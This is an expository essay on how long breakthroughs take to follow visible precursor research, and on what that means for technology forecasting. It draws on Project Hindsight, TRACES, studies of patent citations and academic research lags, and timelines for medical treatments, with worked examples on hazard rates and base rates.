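# Lead Times Before Research Breakthroughs, and Technology Forecasting When Innovation Speeds Up

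## What a lead time is and what a forecast needs from it

Technology forecasting means estimating which new machines, materials and techniques will appear, when, how well they will perform and how fast they will spread. Governments use it to plan weapons programmes and research budgets, and firms use it to plan products and monitor competitors. Breakthroughs, research results that change what a field does next, are the hardest thing to forecast. If they follow some earlier, visible event at a predictable interval, a planner who sees the event can prepare. Forecasters also rely on past intervals and trends, which may become less useful when innovation speeds up.

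Technology forecasting took shape as a discipline after the Second World War. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a National Research Council report for the US defence and intelligence agencies, dates the modern discipline to 1945, when a committee under Theodore von Kármán surveyed wartime technology for the US Army Air Forces in *Toward New Horizons*. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, then developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. In 1964 RAND published a Delphi study in which Gordon and Helmer asked participants to list scientific breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. By 1972 a volume on technological forecasting, now in Routledge's catalogue, included a chapter on forecasting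 breakthroughs, Lauren B. Doyle's "How to Plot a Breakthrough".

Nobody can check a forecast's accuracy until the date it predicts has passed. The National Research Council therefore prefers to judge a forecast by whether a decision maker can act on it, and whether the resulting decision turns out better than it would have without the forecast. By that standard, how much warning a forecast gives matters as much as whether it is right.

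### Starting and stopping the clock

A precursor is an earlier event or pattern that someone proposes as a sign that a breakthrough is coming. The lead time is the interval between a precursor observable at the time and the breakthrough it precedes. A laboratory notebook that historians first open forty years later doesn't count, because it could not have warned anyone. The user of a forecast also needs time to act on it, called the response time. The usable warning is the lead time minus the response time. If a laboratory result precedes a new weapon by 12 years and an army needs 15 years to field a defence, the usable warning is minus three years, even if the forecast is accurate.

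Governments take a long time to respond. The Defense Department office that sponsored the National Research Council's work asked for a forecast horizon (how far ahead a forecast looks) of 10 to 20 years, because research, strategy development and military procurement take about that long. This horizon reflects what the office needed and isn't evidence that anyone can foresee technology that far ahead.

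A lead time also depends on which events are chosen as its start and end, and this choice can affect the result more than anything else. The National Research Council describes the discovery of the electron as a breakthrough that led to transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors, and dates it to 1879. Most histories give 1897, the year of J. J. Thomson's cathode-ray measurements, so the earlier date may be a mistake. Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor in 1947, and Intel began selling a microprocessor in 1971. The same history therefore gives lead times of 50 years to the transistor and 74 to the microprocessor if counted from 1897, or 68 and 92 if counted from 1879. A separate and arguably more serious objection is that a physicist in 1897 could not have treated the electron as a sign of the microprocessor in particular.

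*Long Waves* (Silverberg 2003), a review of research on long cycles in economic history, finds no obvious objective way to decide which innovations count as radical and calls their dating "highly controversial and ambiguous". Most researchers who compiled long lists of innovations relied on expert opinion to choose them. One widely used list concentrated on inventions, but the economists who borrowed it wanted innovations, the points at which inventions enter use. Where sources disagreed, Silverberg and his co-author Verspagen took the earliest date. This rule is consistent, but it shortens intervals that end at the innovation and lengthens those that begin there.

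The lead time changes again if it is measured to the economic effect of the research instead of the research result. Silverberg reports that in his work with Lehnert, innovative activity had almost no correlation with productivity growth in the same period but was a good predictor of productivity growth 20 to 30 years later, because a new technology affects the economy only as it spreads. The National Research Council adds that some disruptive technologies, including the smartphone, came from combining things that engineers already understood well. A lead time measured to market disruption may therefore not end in a research breakthrough. Any figure for a lead time needs to come with the test used for a breakthrough, such as a prize, a product on sale or an accepted proof.

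### Why a known average is not enough

Suppose breakthroughs of some kind have come, on average, 20 years after their precursor. Whether a planner can use that number depends on the hazard rate, which the average doesn't show. The hazard rate is the chance that the breakthrough happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet.

Consider a hazard rate that never changes. With a mean wait of 20 years it is 1/20, or about 5% a year, and the chance that the wait lasts longer than *t* years is e^(−t/20). For someone who has already waited *t* years, the chance of arrival within the next five is

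1 − e^(−(t+5)/20) / e^(−t/20) = 1 − e^(−5/20) ≈ 0.22.

The *t* cancels, so a wait of this kind is memoryless, meaning that the time already waited gives no information about the time remaining. After 18 years without a breakthrough, the expected remaining wait is still 20 years.

If lead times instead follow a normal distribution with the same mean of 20 years and a standard deviation of 3 years, the chance of arrival within the next five years depends almost entirely on how long the observer has already waited.

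| Years already waited | Constant hazard, mean 20 | Clock-like wait, mean 20, standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | near 0% |
| 10 | 22% | 5% |
| 15 | 22% | 47% |
| 18 | 22% | 79% |
| 22 | 22% | 96% |

If the wait is clock-like, a planner can put off preparing until the second decade and expect the event about three years after the eighteenth anniversary. Under a constant hazard, however, the time already elapsed gives the planner no reason to prefer one starting date over another.

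If a response takes 10 years, the average usable warning is 10 years under both the constant hazard and the clock-like wait. But about 39% of breakthroughs arrive before the response is complete under the constant hazard, compared with fewer than one in a thousand under the clock-like wait. The middle 80% of lead times runs from about 2 to 46 years in the first case and from about 16 to 24 in the second. A usable interval therefore needs a small spread as well as a known average. A wide spread also makes the average hard to estimate. With ten past cases, the standard error of the mean is about six years under the constant hazard and about one year under the clock-like wait.

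Real hazards need not match either extreme, and they can also fall with time. If a class of problems includes both easy and very hard ones, researchers solve the easy ones early. A problem that has gone unsolved for a long time is then more likely to be a hard one, which is a reason to expect a longer wait.

Taken together, major innovations have arrived more like memoryless events than like events at regular intervals. Silverberg points out that if innovations do not cluster in time, their yearly counts should follow a Poisson process, the standard model of events that arrive independently of one another. He and Lehnert found that the arrival rate in such a model had grown by between half a percent and one percent a year. Even after they removed that trend, the counts varied more than a pure Poisson process allows, so some bunching is real. But tests found no regular period in the bunching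 and no tendency for one cluster to bring on the next. *Breaking the Waves* (2003), in which Silverberg and Verspagen present their regression tests, therefore supports only the weakest of several hypotheses about clustering, which is that the counts vary more than they would if innovations arrived by chance at a steady rate.

De Groot and Franses (2005) read the record differently. In *Cycles in basic innovations*, they fitted a Poisson model with built-in waves to yearly innovation counts from 1764 to 1976 and found cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. If those cycles are real, the hazard rises and falls on a schedule that forecasters could use. The evidence seems thin for that purpose, because the series covers only about three and a half 61-year cycles, and five overlapping waves can fit many irregular curves. Correctly predicting innovations after 1976 would be stronger evidence than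 the fit.

Neither result settles the matter for a single breakthrough. Events from many independent sources look random when combined, even if each source is regular, much as buses from thirty punctual lines reach a busy stop in no obvious order. A total count of innovations could therefore look like a Poisson process even if each innovation followed its precursor after a steady interval. To find out, researchers have to measure the intervals case by case.

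The rising arrival rate also creates a problem for forecasts that rely on old intervals. The rate of innovation is the speed at which a stated measure improves, such as cost, performance or the number of problems solved, and a figure for it means little without the measure. It is usually summarized as a doubling time, the time the measured quantity takes to double, which is about 70 years for growth of one percent a year and about 140 years for half a percent. Change that slow has little effect on a 20-year forecast, but quantities such as computer performance have doubled far faster, and a change in their rate could make old intervals misleading within a single planning cycle.

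### What backward tracing leaves out

Most of what people believe about lead times comes from backward tracing, in which an investigator starts from a known success and dates the research that led to it. This method can show that a breakthrough had precursors and how much earlier they appeared, but it isn't enough for a forecast because it leaves out the precursors that led nowhere.

Accident investigators face a similar problem. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) defines a precursor as an event, or group of events, that must occur for an accident to follow. Such an event precedes every accident of its type by definition, but accident reports don't record how often it occurs without an accident following.

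A made-up example shows how much that missing quantity matters. Suppose 10 of 10,000 research topics will yield a breakthrough. The base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs across a whole class of cases, is then one in a thousand. Suppose also that some sign, perhaps a sudden influx of researchers, appears in 90% of the topics that will succeed and in 1% of the rest. The sign will appear in 9 of the 10 breakthrough topics, but it will also produce about 100 false alarms among the other 9,990.

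A historian who traces the ten breakthroughs backwards finds the sign in nine of them. A forecaster at the beginning sees the sign in 109 topics and cannot tell which nine will succeed, so each has about an 8% chance. For the false alarms not to outnumber the hits, the sign would have to appear in fewer than one in a thousand of the topics that come to nothing. Historians do not measure that rate when they trace only the breakthroughs.

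An 8% chance is still about eighty times the base rate, so the sign has some value. A research funder who can place 109 small bets might be happy with nine successes, but a ministry that must rebuild an air defence system each time the sign appears would run out of money long before the ninth. The base rate matters as much as the sign. If 100 of the 10,000 topics were going to succeed, the same sign would give 90 hits and 99 false alarms, which is close to even odds.

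False alarms are also harder to recognise than the arithmetic suggests, because at any date some true signs have not yet been followed by a breakthrough. Under a constant hazard with a mean wait of 20 years, 47% of true signs have led to nothing after 15 years, and an observer cannot tell them from false alarms. If waits vary little around that mean, 30 years without a breakthrough almost proves a false alarm. A small spread therefore helps a forecaster both time the preparation and know when to give up. An investigator who averages only the completed waits underestimates the typical lead time, because this omits the long waits still running.

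The National Research Council partly makes the same mistake. It proposes new enabling tools as a signpost of disruptive technology, and cites instruments for manipulating matter at the nanoscale, which led to nanotechnology, and microfluidic devices, which made new kinds of biological analysis possible. The examples are plausible, but all of them are successes, and the report does not count the new tools that disrupted nothing. To correct this, forecasters can follow the report's own later advice and study technologies that failed to produce the disruption their creators hoped for as closely as those that succeeded.

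Asking experts which signs they trust does not fill the gap either. *Forecasting Technology Discontinuities in the ICT Industry* (2015) asked specialists inside and outside firms how far various signals help them predict a technological break. Such ratings record what experts find useful, which is also skewed toward the successes they remember. A forecast needs a count of all the topics that showed a sign, including those where no breakthrough followed. That count is feasible mainly where a field keeps good records of its whole output, as biomedicine does.

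### The question as AI forecasters left it in 2020

The most explicit recent attempt to set a research agenda for these problems came from the field of artificial intelligence. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used a Delphi process to find out which questions deserved work. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 answered the opening questionnaire, and 12 went on to score the resulting questions from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The question "How effective can long term forecasting of AI progress be?" received a mean of 4.10 for importance and 2.13 for feasibility, the lowest feasibility score on the list.

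The panel's score of 2.13 reflects how feasible it would be to find out whether long-term forecasting works, not whether it works. Only nine people rated the item, and the organisers had not defined "effective" or "long term" for them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later defined near-term forecasts as looking less than two years ahead, mid-term forecasts as two to five years, and long-term forecasts as more than five. By that definition, the entire 10-to-20-year horizon that the defence planners wanted is long-term, and so are most of the lead times that a government could use.

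Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example of a successful forecast. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the human champion in 1997. This forecast was possible because chess had a rating scale and thirty years of data. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that machine intelligence in general has no comparable measure of progress, and a trend line cannot anticipate a sudden jump. One question they recommend for close study is which indicators or milestones might precede discontinuous progress toward radically transformative AI, but they offer no such precursor themselves.

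The panel gave its highest importance score, 4.62, to the related question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress, whether against historical data or near-term results. It also rated this question fairly feasible, at 3.84. The difficulty is that a forecast that looks more than five years ahead takes more than five years to check, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues left open whether success over shorter periods is evidence of success over longer ones.

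## Weapons and inventions traced back to their research

In the 1960s two branches of the US government paid investigators to trace finished technologies back to the research behind them, and the investigators reached opposite conclusions. The Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research budget had made weapons better. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which mainly funds university science, commissioned its own study in reply. Both studies started from successes, so, like all backward tracing, they left out research that led nowhere. Neither sponsor asked for a lead time, but the investigators dated each piece of research, so their results show how long it took to reach use and how much the answer depends on the rules for counting.

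### Project Hindsight

*Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) covers 20 weapons and pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, two naval mines, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. Teams of military and civilian specialists compared each system with the older one it replaced and listed what was new. They asked the engineers who used each new component where the idea had come from, then asked that source the same question, and repeated this until they reached the originator.

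The teams counted research in "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first showed it to be feasible. They documented 710 events. Each team had only about three months per system, and the office estimated that a fuller search would have found two to three times as many. The office classed 9% of the events as science, meaning theory and experiments about natural phenomena, and 91% as technology, which included new materials, new devices and the measurements that designers needed.

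*Project Hindsight* (Sherwin and Isenson, 1967) had already reported the main result in *Science*. Sherwin had overseen the project at the Pentagon, and Isenson, an army colonel, had directed it. They found that newer weapons were better because of many innovations working together. Only 10% of those innovations existed when engineers designed the older weapons, which had been in use 10 to 20 years earlier. Much of this result follows from the method, because the teams were looking for things that the older weapon lacked, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that research reaches the field quickly.

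According to the final report, directed basic research, which starts from an assigned problem, entered weapon development about nine years after the idea was conceived. Some undirected basic research, which starts from curiosity about a phenomenon, took 20 years or more to do so.

These figures describe single events, but a weapon draws on many. The howitzer needed five to seven events to improve on its predecessor, Minuteman II needed about 50 to improve on Minuteman I, and one of the naval mines needed more than 100. One event, or a handful, almost never accounted for much of the improvement. A weapon can therefore have dozens of lead times, and an investigator who reports only one has to choose among them.

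Many events also came too late to serve as warnings. About 41% of those behind the Lance missile, and 60% of those behind Minuteman II, happened after development of the weapon had begun, so an observer who waited for the research to be complete before predicting either weapon would have predicted it after the contract was signed. In three cases, including Lance, the government started development after being assured that the necessary knowledge already existed, but the dates of the events show that it did not. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering explains that design engineers had extrapolated from experience and needed new research when the extrapolation proved too optimistic.

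Polaris, the first US ballistic missile launched from submarines, shows that urgency can shorten lead times. Its developers finished about five years ahead of the original target, partly by using surprisingly little new technology, because the schedule was too tight for research that would take long to produce results. They adapted the launching system from pre-1945 torpedo technology. A forecaster who assumed the usual delay between new research and its use would have predicted Polaris too late.

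Even a well-informed observer might have misjudged the early research. The office sampled important scientific contributions from outside the circle of recognised experts and found a common pattern. The researcher's peers, who were best placed to judge the work, knew about it but disagreed sharply about its merit, and the researcher had to leave the group and find new funding.

### TRACES and the Battelle study

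The NSF's reply appeared in 1968 as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, known as TRACES. The IIT Research Institute in Chicago worked closely with NSF staff to prepare it. Its researchers traced five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (ceramic materials used in early computer memories), and matrix isolation, a technique for trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas so chemists can study them.

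The events were sorted into three categories: non-mission research, which scientists undertake without a practical goal; mission-oriented research; and development. Non-mission research made up about 70% of the events and was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The earliest events dated from the 1850s.

The research behind ferrites can be traced to crystal chemistry in 1895. It continued, with gaps of many years, through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, and led to a burst of work on ferrites in the 1930s. Ferrites were first used commercially in the early 1950s, when computer makers needed memory. The lead time was nearly 60 years from the crystal chemistry and about 20 from the burst of work. The crystal chemistry was not a usable sign of computer memory. The work of the 1930s was a more plausible sign, but ferrites became memory components only because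 someone else invented the electronic computer.

The NSF later commissioned a follow-up from Battelle, a contract research organisation, which reported in 1973. Like TRACES, the follow-up drew general conclusions from a few radical innovations. The textbook chapter *How Is Science Done?* shows the range of intervals in such case histories with a table of the years from conception to realisation for 18 inventions. The shortest interval is about one month, from December 1895 to January 1896, for the medical use of X-rays. The instant camera took two years, the video tape recorder six, hybrid corn 25 and photography 56.

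The mean of the 18 intervals is 19 years, the median is 15.5 and the standard deviation is about 14. This spread is much closer to what a constant hazard would produce, where the standard deviation equals the mean, than to waits of nearly equal length, although the list is not a random sample. A planner who needed ten years to respond would have been too late, or only just in time, for six of the 18.

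The dates are also open to dispute. The table dates the conception of Xerox copying to 1935 and its realisation to 1950, an interval of 15 years. Chester Carlson made the first xerographic copy in 1938, and Xerox introduced the 914, the machine that brought copying into ordinary offices, in 1959. The interval between those two events is 21 years.

### How the rules produced opposite answers

Each result favoured the kind of research its sponsor mainly paid for. The Defense Department's report suggested that a budget for mathematics and physical science might be about a tenth of the budget for weapons technology. But most of the disagreement follows from how far back the investigators looked and how they classified what they found, so bad faith isn't needed to explain it.

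Hindsight's teams traced each technology back to about 1945. If a weapon's predecessor had used a cruder version of the technology, they went back only to the predecessor's development. They accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935. These rules limited the intervals they could measure. Development of the Hound Dog missile began in 1956, so the technology events behind it could be at most about 11 years old by then, and the scientific events at most 21. The "20 or more years" that some undirected research took is close to the longest interval the rules allowed.

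A made-up example shows how much such a limit can change the results. Suppose an innovation drew on 100 events. Seventy were undirected research, done on average 25 years earlier with a standard deviation of eight years. The other 30 were directed, done on average eight years earlier with a standard deviation of four. The overall average age is about 20 years. If the ages follow normal distributions and every event more than 15 years old is discarded, about seven undirected events and 29 directed ones remain. The undirected share falls from 70% to about 20%, and the average age falls to about eight years. The limit thus makes a history that resembled the TRACES results resemble those of Hindsight.

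The limit brings the share only part of the way down to Hindsight's 9%, and the definitions probably account for much of the rest. Hindsight classified work by its content, so developing a new material counted as technology whatever the researcher's motive. TRACES classified events by purpose, and might have counted the same work as non-mission research if nobody had a use in mind. Hindsight also reported that fewer than 16% of its technology events drew on science done after 1935. The others applied nineteenth-century theory, came from practical experiment, or needed no scientific explanation. Hindsight treated that earlier theory as background, whereas TRACES reached back far enough to count some of it as research events.

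Counting every event equally was also a problem for forecasting, because a forecaster could learn far more about the future of electronics from the transistor than from an improved capacitor. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering defended the practice by pointing out that a transistor would have been of little value in a missile's computer if the capacitors had still been large and leaky. That is a good argument that the missile needed both, but not that both were equally informative.

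Searching further back would not necessarily have made Hindsight more useful for forecasting. Older research gives a longer apparent warning but less indication of which invention will follow. Crystal chemistry in 1895, for example, preceded many developments besides computer memory. Recent, directed work indicates its result much more clearly but leaves much less time to prepare. Even for recent work, the link to a particular weapon is loose, since more than 80% of Hindsight's events were used in more than one weapon.

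The US Army returned to the method between 2004 and 2006. In the *Hindsight Revisited* studies, Chait, Lyons and colleagues examined the critical technology events behind the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles, from conceptual design to full-scale production. The studies were meant to help the Army manage its research. Knowing which conditions helped past projects succeed is useful for that, even if it doesn't help much in predicting when the next success will come.

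### Measurements from firms, patents and grants

Later researchers replaced case histories with larger samples. In *Academic research and industrial innovation*, Mansfield (1991) asked research executives at a random sample of 76 major American firms in seven manufacturing industries about products and processes introduced between 1975 and 1985. Without recent academic research, about 11% of the products and 9% of the processes could not have been developed or would have been delayed by at least a year.

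For these innovations, the mean interval from the academic finding to the first sale or use was 7.0 years. Industry averages ranged from 4.2 years for instruments to 9.8 for metals. When an innovation needed several findings, Mansfield measured from the last one. He also counted research as recent only if it came within 15 years of the innovation, although some observers in the drug industry thought this too short. Both rules shorten the average. If lags had been spread evenly over those 15 years, their mean would have been 7.5, so an average near seven is weak evidence of a natural lag of about that length.

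Mansfield's average has some support from an earlier study by Gellman, which covered innovations from 1953 to 1973. It had no 15-year limit and found a mean lag of 7.2 years for innovations based on academic research. Mansfield found the agreement reassuring but warned that the samples differed in many respects. The agreement suggests that the average changed little over about three decades. It doesn't show that individual lags were similar, because Mansfield collected only an average from each firm. His standard error of 0.6 years implies that even those firm averages had a standard deviation of roughly four years, and single innovations must have varied more.

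Larger firms took longer. In Mansfield's regression, each additional billion dollars of annual sales added 0.38 years to the lag. Outside the metals industry, the predicted lag was about six years for a firm with $1 billion in sales and 13 years for one with $20 billion. Firm size and whether the firm was in the metals industry together explained only 30% of the variation between firms, so a forecaster who knew both could still not have predicted the lag well.

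Citations let researchers measure far more cases without relying on anyone's memory. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked nearly five million US patents, filed from 1976 to 2015, with 32 million scientific articles published from 1945 to 2013. *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017), an account from Jones's university, explains their measure of distance, in which an article that a patent cites directly is at distance one, an article cited by that article is at distance two, and so on. Patent applications came about six years on average after the articles they cited directly, while indirect links typically formed within 20 years.

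This design partly corrects the flaw in backward tracing, because it starts with articles in general as well as with successful patents. Among articles cited at least once, 80% connected to a later patent. A link to a patent is therefore too common to identify the few articles that will lead to a breakthrough, and most patents are not breakthroughs anyway.

The European Research Council, which funds research led by individual scientists, measured a similar interval and found it much shorter. *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (Science|Business, 2023) reports that the council analyzed 6,671 projects funded between 2007 and 2016, and that patent applications had cited research from 40% of them. The average delay from publication to citation was 3.7 years, although for some papers it was 10 or even 12.

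Part of the difference from Ahmadpoor and Jones probably comes from the length of observation. A project funded in 2016 had produced papers for no more than about seven years by the time of the report, so its slowest citations could not yet appear. Suppose that waits follow a constant hazard with a mean of six years, and that an observer can follow each paper for only ten. The mean of the waits completed by then is

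6 − 10e^(−10/6) / (1 − e^(−10/6)) ≈ 3.7 years.

The exact match is a coincidence, because real papers had different observation periods and the two studies counted citations differently. But the calculation shows that the same underlying delay can produce both averages.

Kordal, Cahoy and colleagues (2016), in *Discovery Process*, measured lead time from an earlier point, the start of the research project. They took the patents issued to the University of California in 2012, matched those that cited government support with the abstracts of the grants, and measured how long research had gone on before the patent filing. The median was 11.3 years for projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, and 5.5 for those funded by the NSF, with "a wide diversity in lead time". The gap between the agencies could reflect slower biomedical work or how long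 each agency keeps renewing the same grant. It is hard to tell from one university system's patents in a single year.

### Why the intervals cannot be averaged

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical interval | Spread or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | Idea from directed basic research | Use in developing a weapon | About 9 years | Some undirected events 20 years or more; search back to about 1945, or 1935 for science |
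| TRACES | Non-mission research event | Innovation | Most frequent at 20 to 30 years | Events as early as the 1850s |
| *How Is Science Done?* | Conception | Realisation | Mean 19 years, median 15.5 | One month to 56 years |
| Mansfield | Last academic finding needed | First sale or use | Mean 7.0 years | Industry means 4.2 to 9.8; limit of 15 |
| Ahmadpoor and Jones | Publication of an article | Application for a patent citing it | Mean about 6 years | Indirect links typically within 20 |
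| Kordal and colleagues | Start of the research project | Patent filing | Median 11.3 years (NIH), 5.5 (NSF) | "Wide diversity" |
| European Research Council | Publication of a paper | Citation in a patent application | Mean 3.7 years | Up to 10 or 12 |

The figures measure different, overlapping periods between research and use. For example, an invention might have a project that starts in 1980, a decisive paper in 1984, a patent filing in 1986 and a first sale in 1993. That is six years from project to patent, two from paper to patent, and nine from paper to sale. The average of these, just under six years, doesn't describe any stage of the invention's history.

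The studies also count different things. A patent that cites 30 articles supplies 30 intervals to a citation study but only one to a list of inventions. Some of the figures are means, others are medians, and the TRACES figure marks the period when events were most frequent. Above all, the endpoints differ in importance. A patent citation is routine, whereas TRACES chose its innovations for their significance. Averaging the two would mix ordinary progress with the breakthroughs forecasters most want to predict.

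### How far an order of magnitude helps

One could still defend the studies as a rough guide. Most of the typical intervals fall between about four and 30 years, so research seems to take years or decades to come into use, rather than months or centuries. Jones similarly says that discoveries pay off "in a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years in the future".

The defence is reasonable for a funder who supports thousands of projects, because early and late results offset each other and make errors about each one tolerable. Mansfield used the seven-year average to estimate the social return on academic research, assuming that benefits would run from the seventh to the fourteenth year after the spending. He arrived at 28% a year. If the lag were 14 years and everything else stayed the same, his equation would give about 15%, and the research would still look worthwhile.

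A rough average is much less useful to a planner who is waiting for one particular technology. Lead times of seven and 25 years both fit "years or decades", but only the longer one gives enough warning to someone who needs ten years to respond. Individual intervals vary even more than the averages, and in the textbook list the longest is about 700 times the shortest.

The wait can also depend on demand rather than research. The National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) describes how a faulty furnace at the glassmaker Corning led to an unusually strong glass-ceramic in 1953. Corning unveiled a strengthened glass called Chemcor in 1961, could not find a steady market, and shelved it in 1971. In 2007 Apple wanted a thinner, clearer version for the iPhone and asked for it within six weeks. The phone came 54 years after the accident. Corning spent most of that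 time waiting for a customer, and no study of how quickly research matures would have predicted when one would appear.

Industry-specific averages might be more useful if an industry's products all pass through similar stages. *R&D Life Cycles* (Rappa, 2015), prepared for Connecticut's legislature, concluded that most business sectors appear to have no average time for developing a new product. The exception was pharmaceuticals, where discovering, developing and reviewing a new drug took about 15 years on average.

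## Medical treatments from discovery to patient

Medicine is a likely place to find a stable lead time, because regulators make every new drug pass through the same stages in the same order. *Translational medicine*, a review of how research reaches patients, numbers the stages T0 to T4. T0 is discovery in the laboratory. At T1, researchers give the treatment to people for the first time in a phase 1 trial, usually to find a safe dose. T2 covers phase 2 trials, which look for signs that the treatment works, and phase 3 trials, which compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in many more patients. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether the treatment can be sold. T3 and T4 cover the treatment's use in ordinary practice and across the wider population.

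The rules set the order of the stages but not their length, and they don't apply to T0. The review estimates that a discovery takes 15 to 20 years to get through all the stages, if it ever does.

### The 24-year figure and the 17-year figure

In a well-known 2008 paper, *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Alexiou and colleagues estimated a median medical lead time of 24 years. They looked for treatments that a study with at least 1,000 citations had claimed to be effective between 1990 and 2004. According to the blog post *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), 32 treatments qualified. For each one, they measured the time from the earliest paper or patent on making or isolating the substance to the first study with that many citations. Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* quotes the median and reports that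 the middle half of the cases took between 14 and 44 years.

The spread is very wide. With a constant hazard and a median of 24 years, the middle half would fall between 10 and 48 years, which is only slightly wider than the real range.

The measurement also ends when a study claims a benefit, and some of those claims were wrong. The median was 44 years for treatments whose reported benefits were later contradicted or found to be smaller. Vitamin E, for example, had been available for decades before observational studies reported implausibly large benefits from it. The median for claims that held up was about 17 years, with a range of 4 to 50. The 24-year figure therefore overstates the typical wait for a treatment that works. The figure also depends on which treatments attract citations. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* points out that the list omits bone marrow transplantation and every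 important antibody drug for cancer.

The 32 cases were traced backward, so they leave out the failures. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) is more useful for forecasting because it followed discoveries forward. It started with 101 articles, published in six leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983, in which researchers explicitly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. By October 2002, about two decades later, 27 of the findings had led to a randomised trial and 19 to a trial with a favourable result. Five, or about 5%, had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors used only one of those treatments extensively.

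The cohort does offer two signs that an observer could have used at the time. Findings that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years rarely led to one later, so a forecaster could reasonably have stopped watching a finding after 12 years without one. Findings also moved into clinical testing about eight times as fast when an author worked in industry, although the uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). This may be because companies choose the most promising findings, but a forecaster can use the sign whether or not industry involvement causes the speed.

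Policy documents and research papers also often state that evidence takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. Slote Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on medical lags and found that the number came from quite different measurements:

- Balas and Boren added up delays from separate studies to estimate the time from original research to use in practice. One of those delays was itself a range of 6 to 13 years. Allowing for that range puts the total anywhere between 17 and 23 years.
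- Grant and colleagues traced five advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of citations. The interval was 13 years for artificial surfactant, which helps premature babies breathe, 21 for intravenous feeding, and 17 for the other three.
- Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper end of a range, from 10 to 17, between the discovery of a drug and its sale.

The agreement could be a coincidence. Slote Morris and colleagues suggest it could also arise because citation indexes, records and memories go back only so far, which limits the lags anyone can measure. Project Hindsight's cut-off dates similarly limited the lags it could measure in weapons research. Without such a limit, intervals can become absurdly long, such as the 306 years the review lists for the electrocardiogram, the recording of the heart's electrical activity.

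The end of the process is also hard to date. Only one of the reviewed studies followed treatments all the way to use in practice, and doctors sometimes adopt a treatment before there is evidence that it works. They widely gave lidocaine to heart-attack patients as a preventive for 25 years without such evidence. Clot-dissolving drugs did not become a standard recommendation until six years after a review of the evidence favoured them.

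As in Mansfield's estimate, the estimated return on research depends on the lag assumed. Slote Morris and colleagues cite a return from the health gains of British cardiovascular research of 13% a year if the lag is 10 years, 9% if it is 17 and 6% if it is 25.

Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, tried to improve the measurement by dating several overlapping tracks of work, such as laboratory research, research on people and regulatory approval, instead of a single line from discovery to patient. Because the stages overlap, their average lengths don't add up to the total. If laboratory work lasts ten years and an eight-year programme of trials begins in its sixth year, the two together take about 13 years, not 18. Dating the tracks separately also shows where a delay occurred, which an overall average does not.

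### Measuring maturity instead of years

McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, tried a different kind of clock, based on how far the underlying science has developed. They started with the 138 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014, leaving out imaging agents and new versions of old drugs. For each drug they identified the associated technology, which was usually its target, the molecule that the drug acts on. They then counted the papers on that technology in PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the running total:

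log N = log L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

Here N is the number of papers published by year *t*, L is the number the literature will eventually approach, *r* sets the speed of growth, and t₀ is the midpoint. The curve has an initiation point, where the growth of log N accelerates most, and an established point, where it slows most. They lie at equal distances on either side of the midpoint, at

t₀ ± acosh(2)/r ≈ t₀ ± 1.32/r.

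If a target's literature will eventually reach 10,000 papers, and its initiation and established points are 25 years apart, initiation comes when only about seven papers exist and the established point when there are about 1,400. At the established point, most of the papers are still to come, but the literature's percentage growth has fallen to two-thirds of its peak, from about 27% a year to about 18%.

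The curve fitted the technologies behind 102 of the drugs. The median initiation point was 1974. The established point came a median of 25 years after initiation, the first clinical trial after about 29 years, and FDA approval after 36. Initiation can come early in the research, as it did for ivacaftor, a drug for cystic fibrosis. Its target's initiation point was 1976, when researchers were looking for genetic markers of the disease. Researchers isolated the gene in 1989, and the FDA approved the drug in 2012, 36 years after initiation and 23 years after the gene was isolated.

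None of the 102 drugs won approval before its established point, so McNamee and colleagues could compare only how long trials took for drugs that entered them before and after that point. The 73 drugs that entered trials after the established point took an average of 8.5 years to win approval, compared with 11.5 years for the 29 that entered earlier. The researchers took this as a sign that drug development is more efficient once the science is mature.

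Some of the three-year difference probably comes from how the drugs were grouped. A drug approved ten years after its established point counts as an early starter only if its trials took more than ten years. The early group will therefore contain more drugs with slow trials, even if maturity has no effect on trial length. Drugs in the whole sample spent an average of 9.4 years in trials. If the standard deviation were 3.5 years and approvals were spread evenly over the 30 years after the established point, early starters would average 10.7 years and late starters 8.8. On those assumptions, the grouping alone would account for about two of the three years.

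The sample also contains no failed drugs, which McNamee and colleagues say would be needed to establish how maturity affects success. They warn that the link may not be causal. Some targets never yield a drug, no matter how much researchers learn about them.

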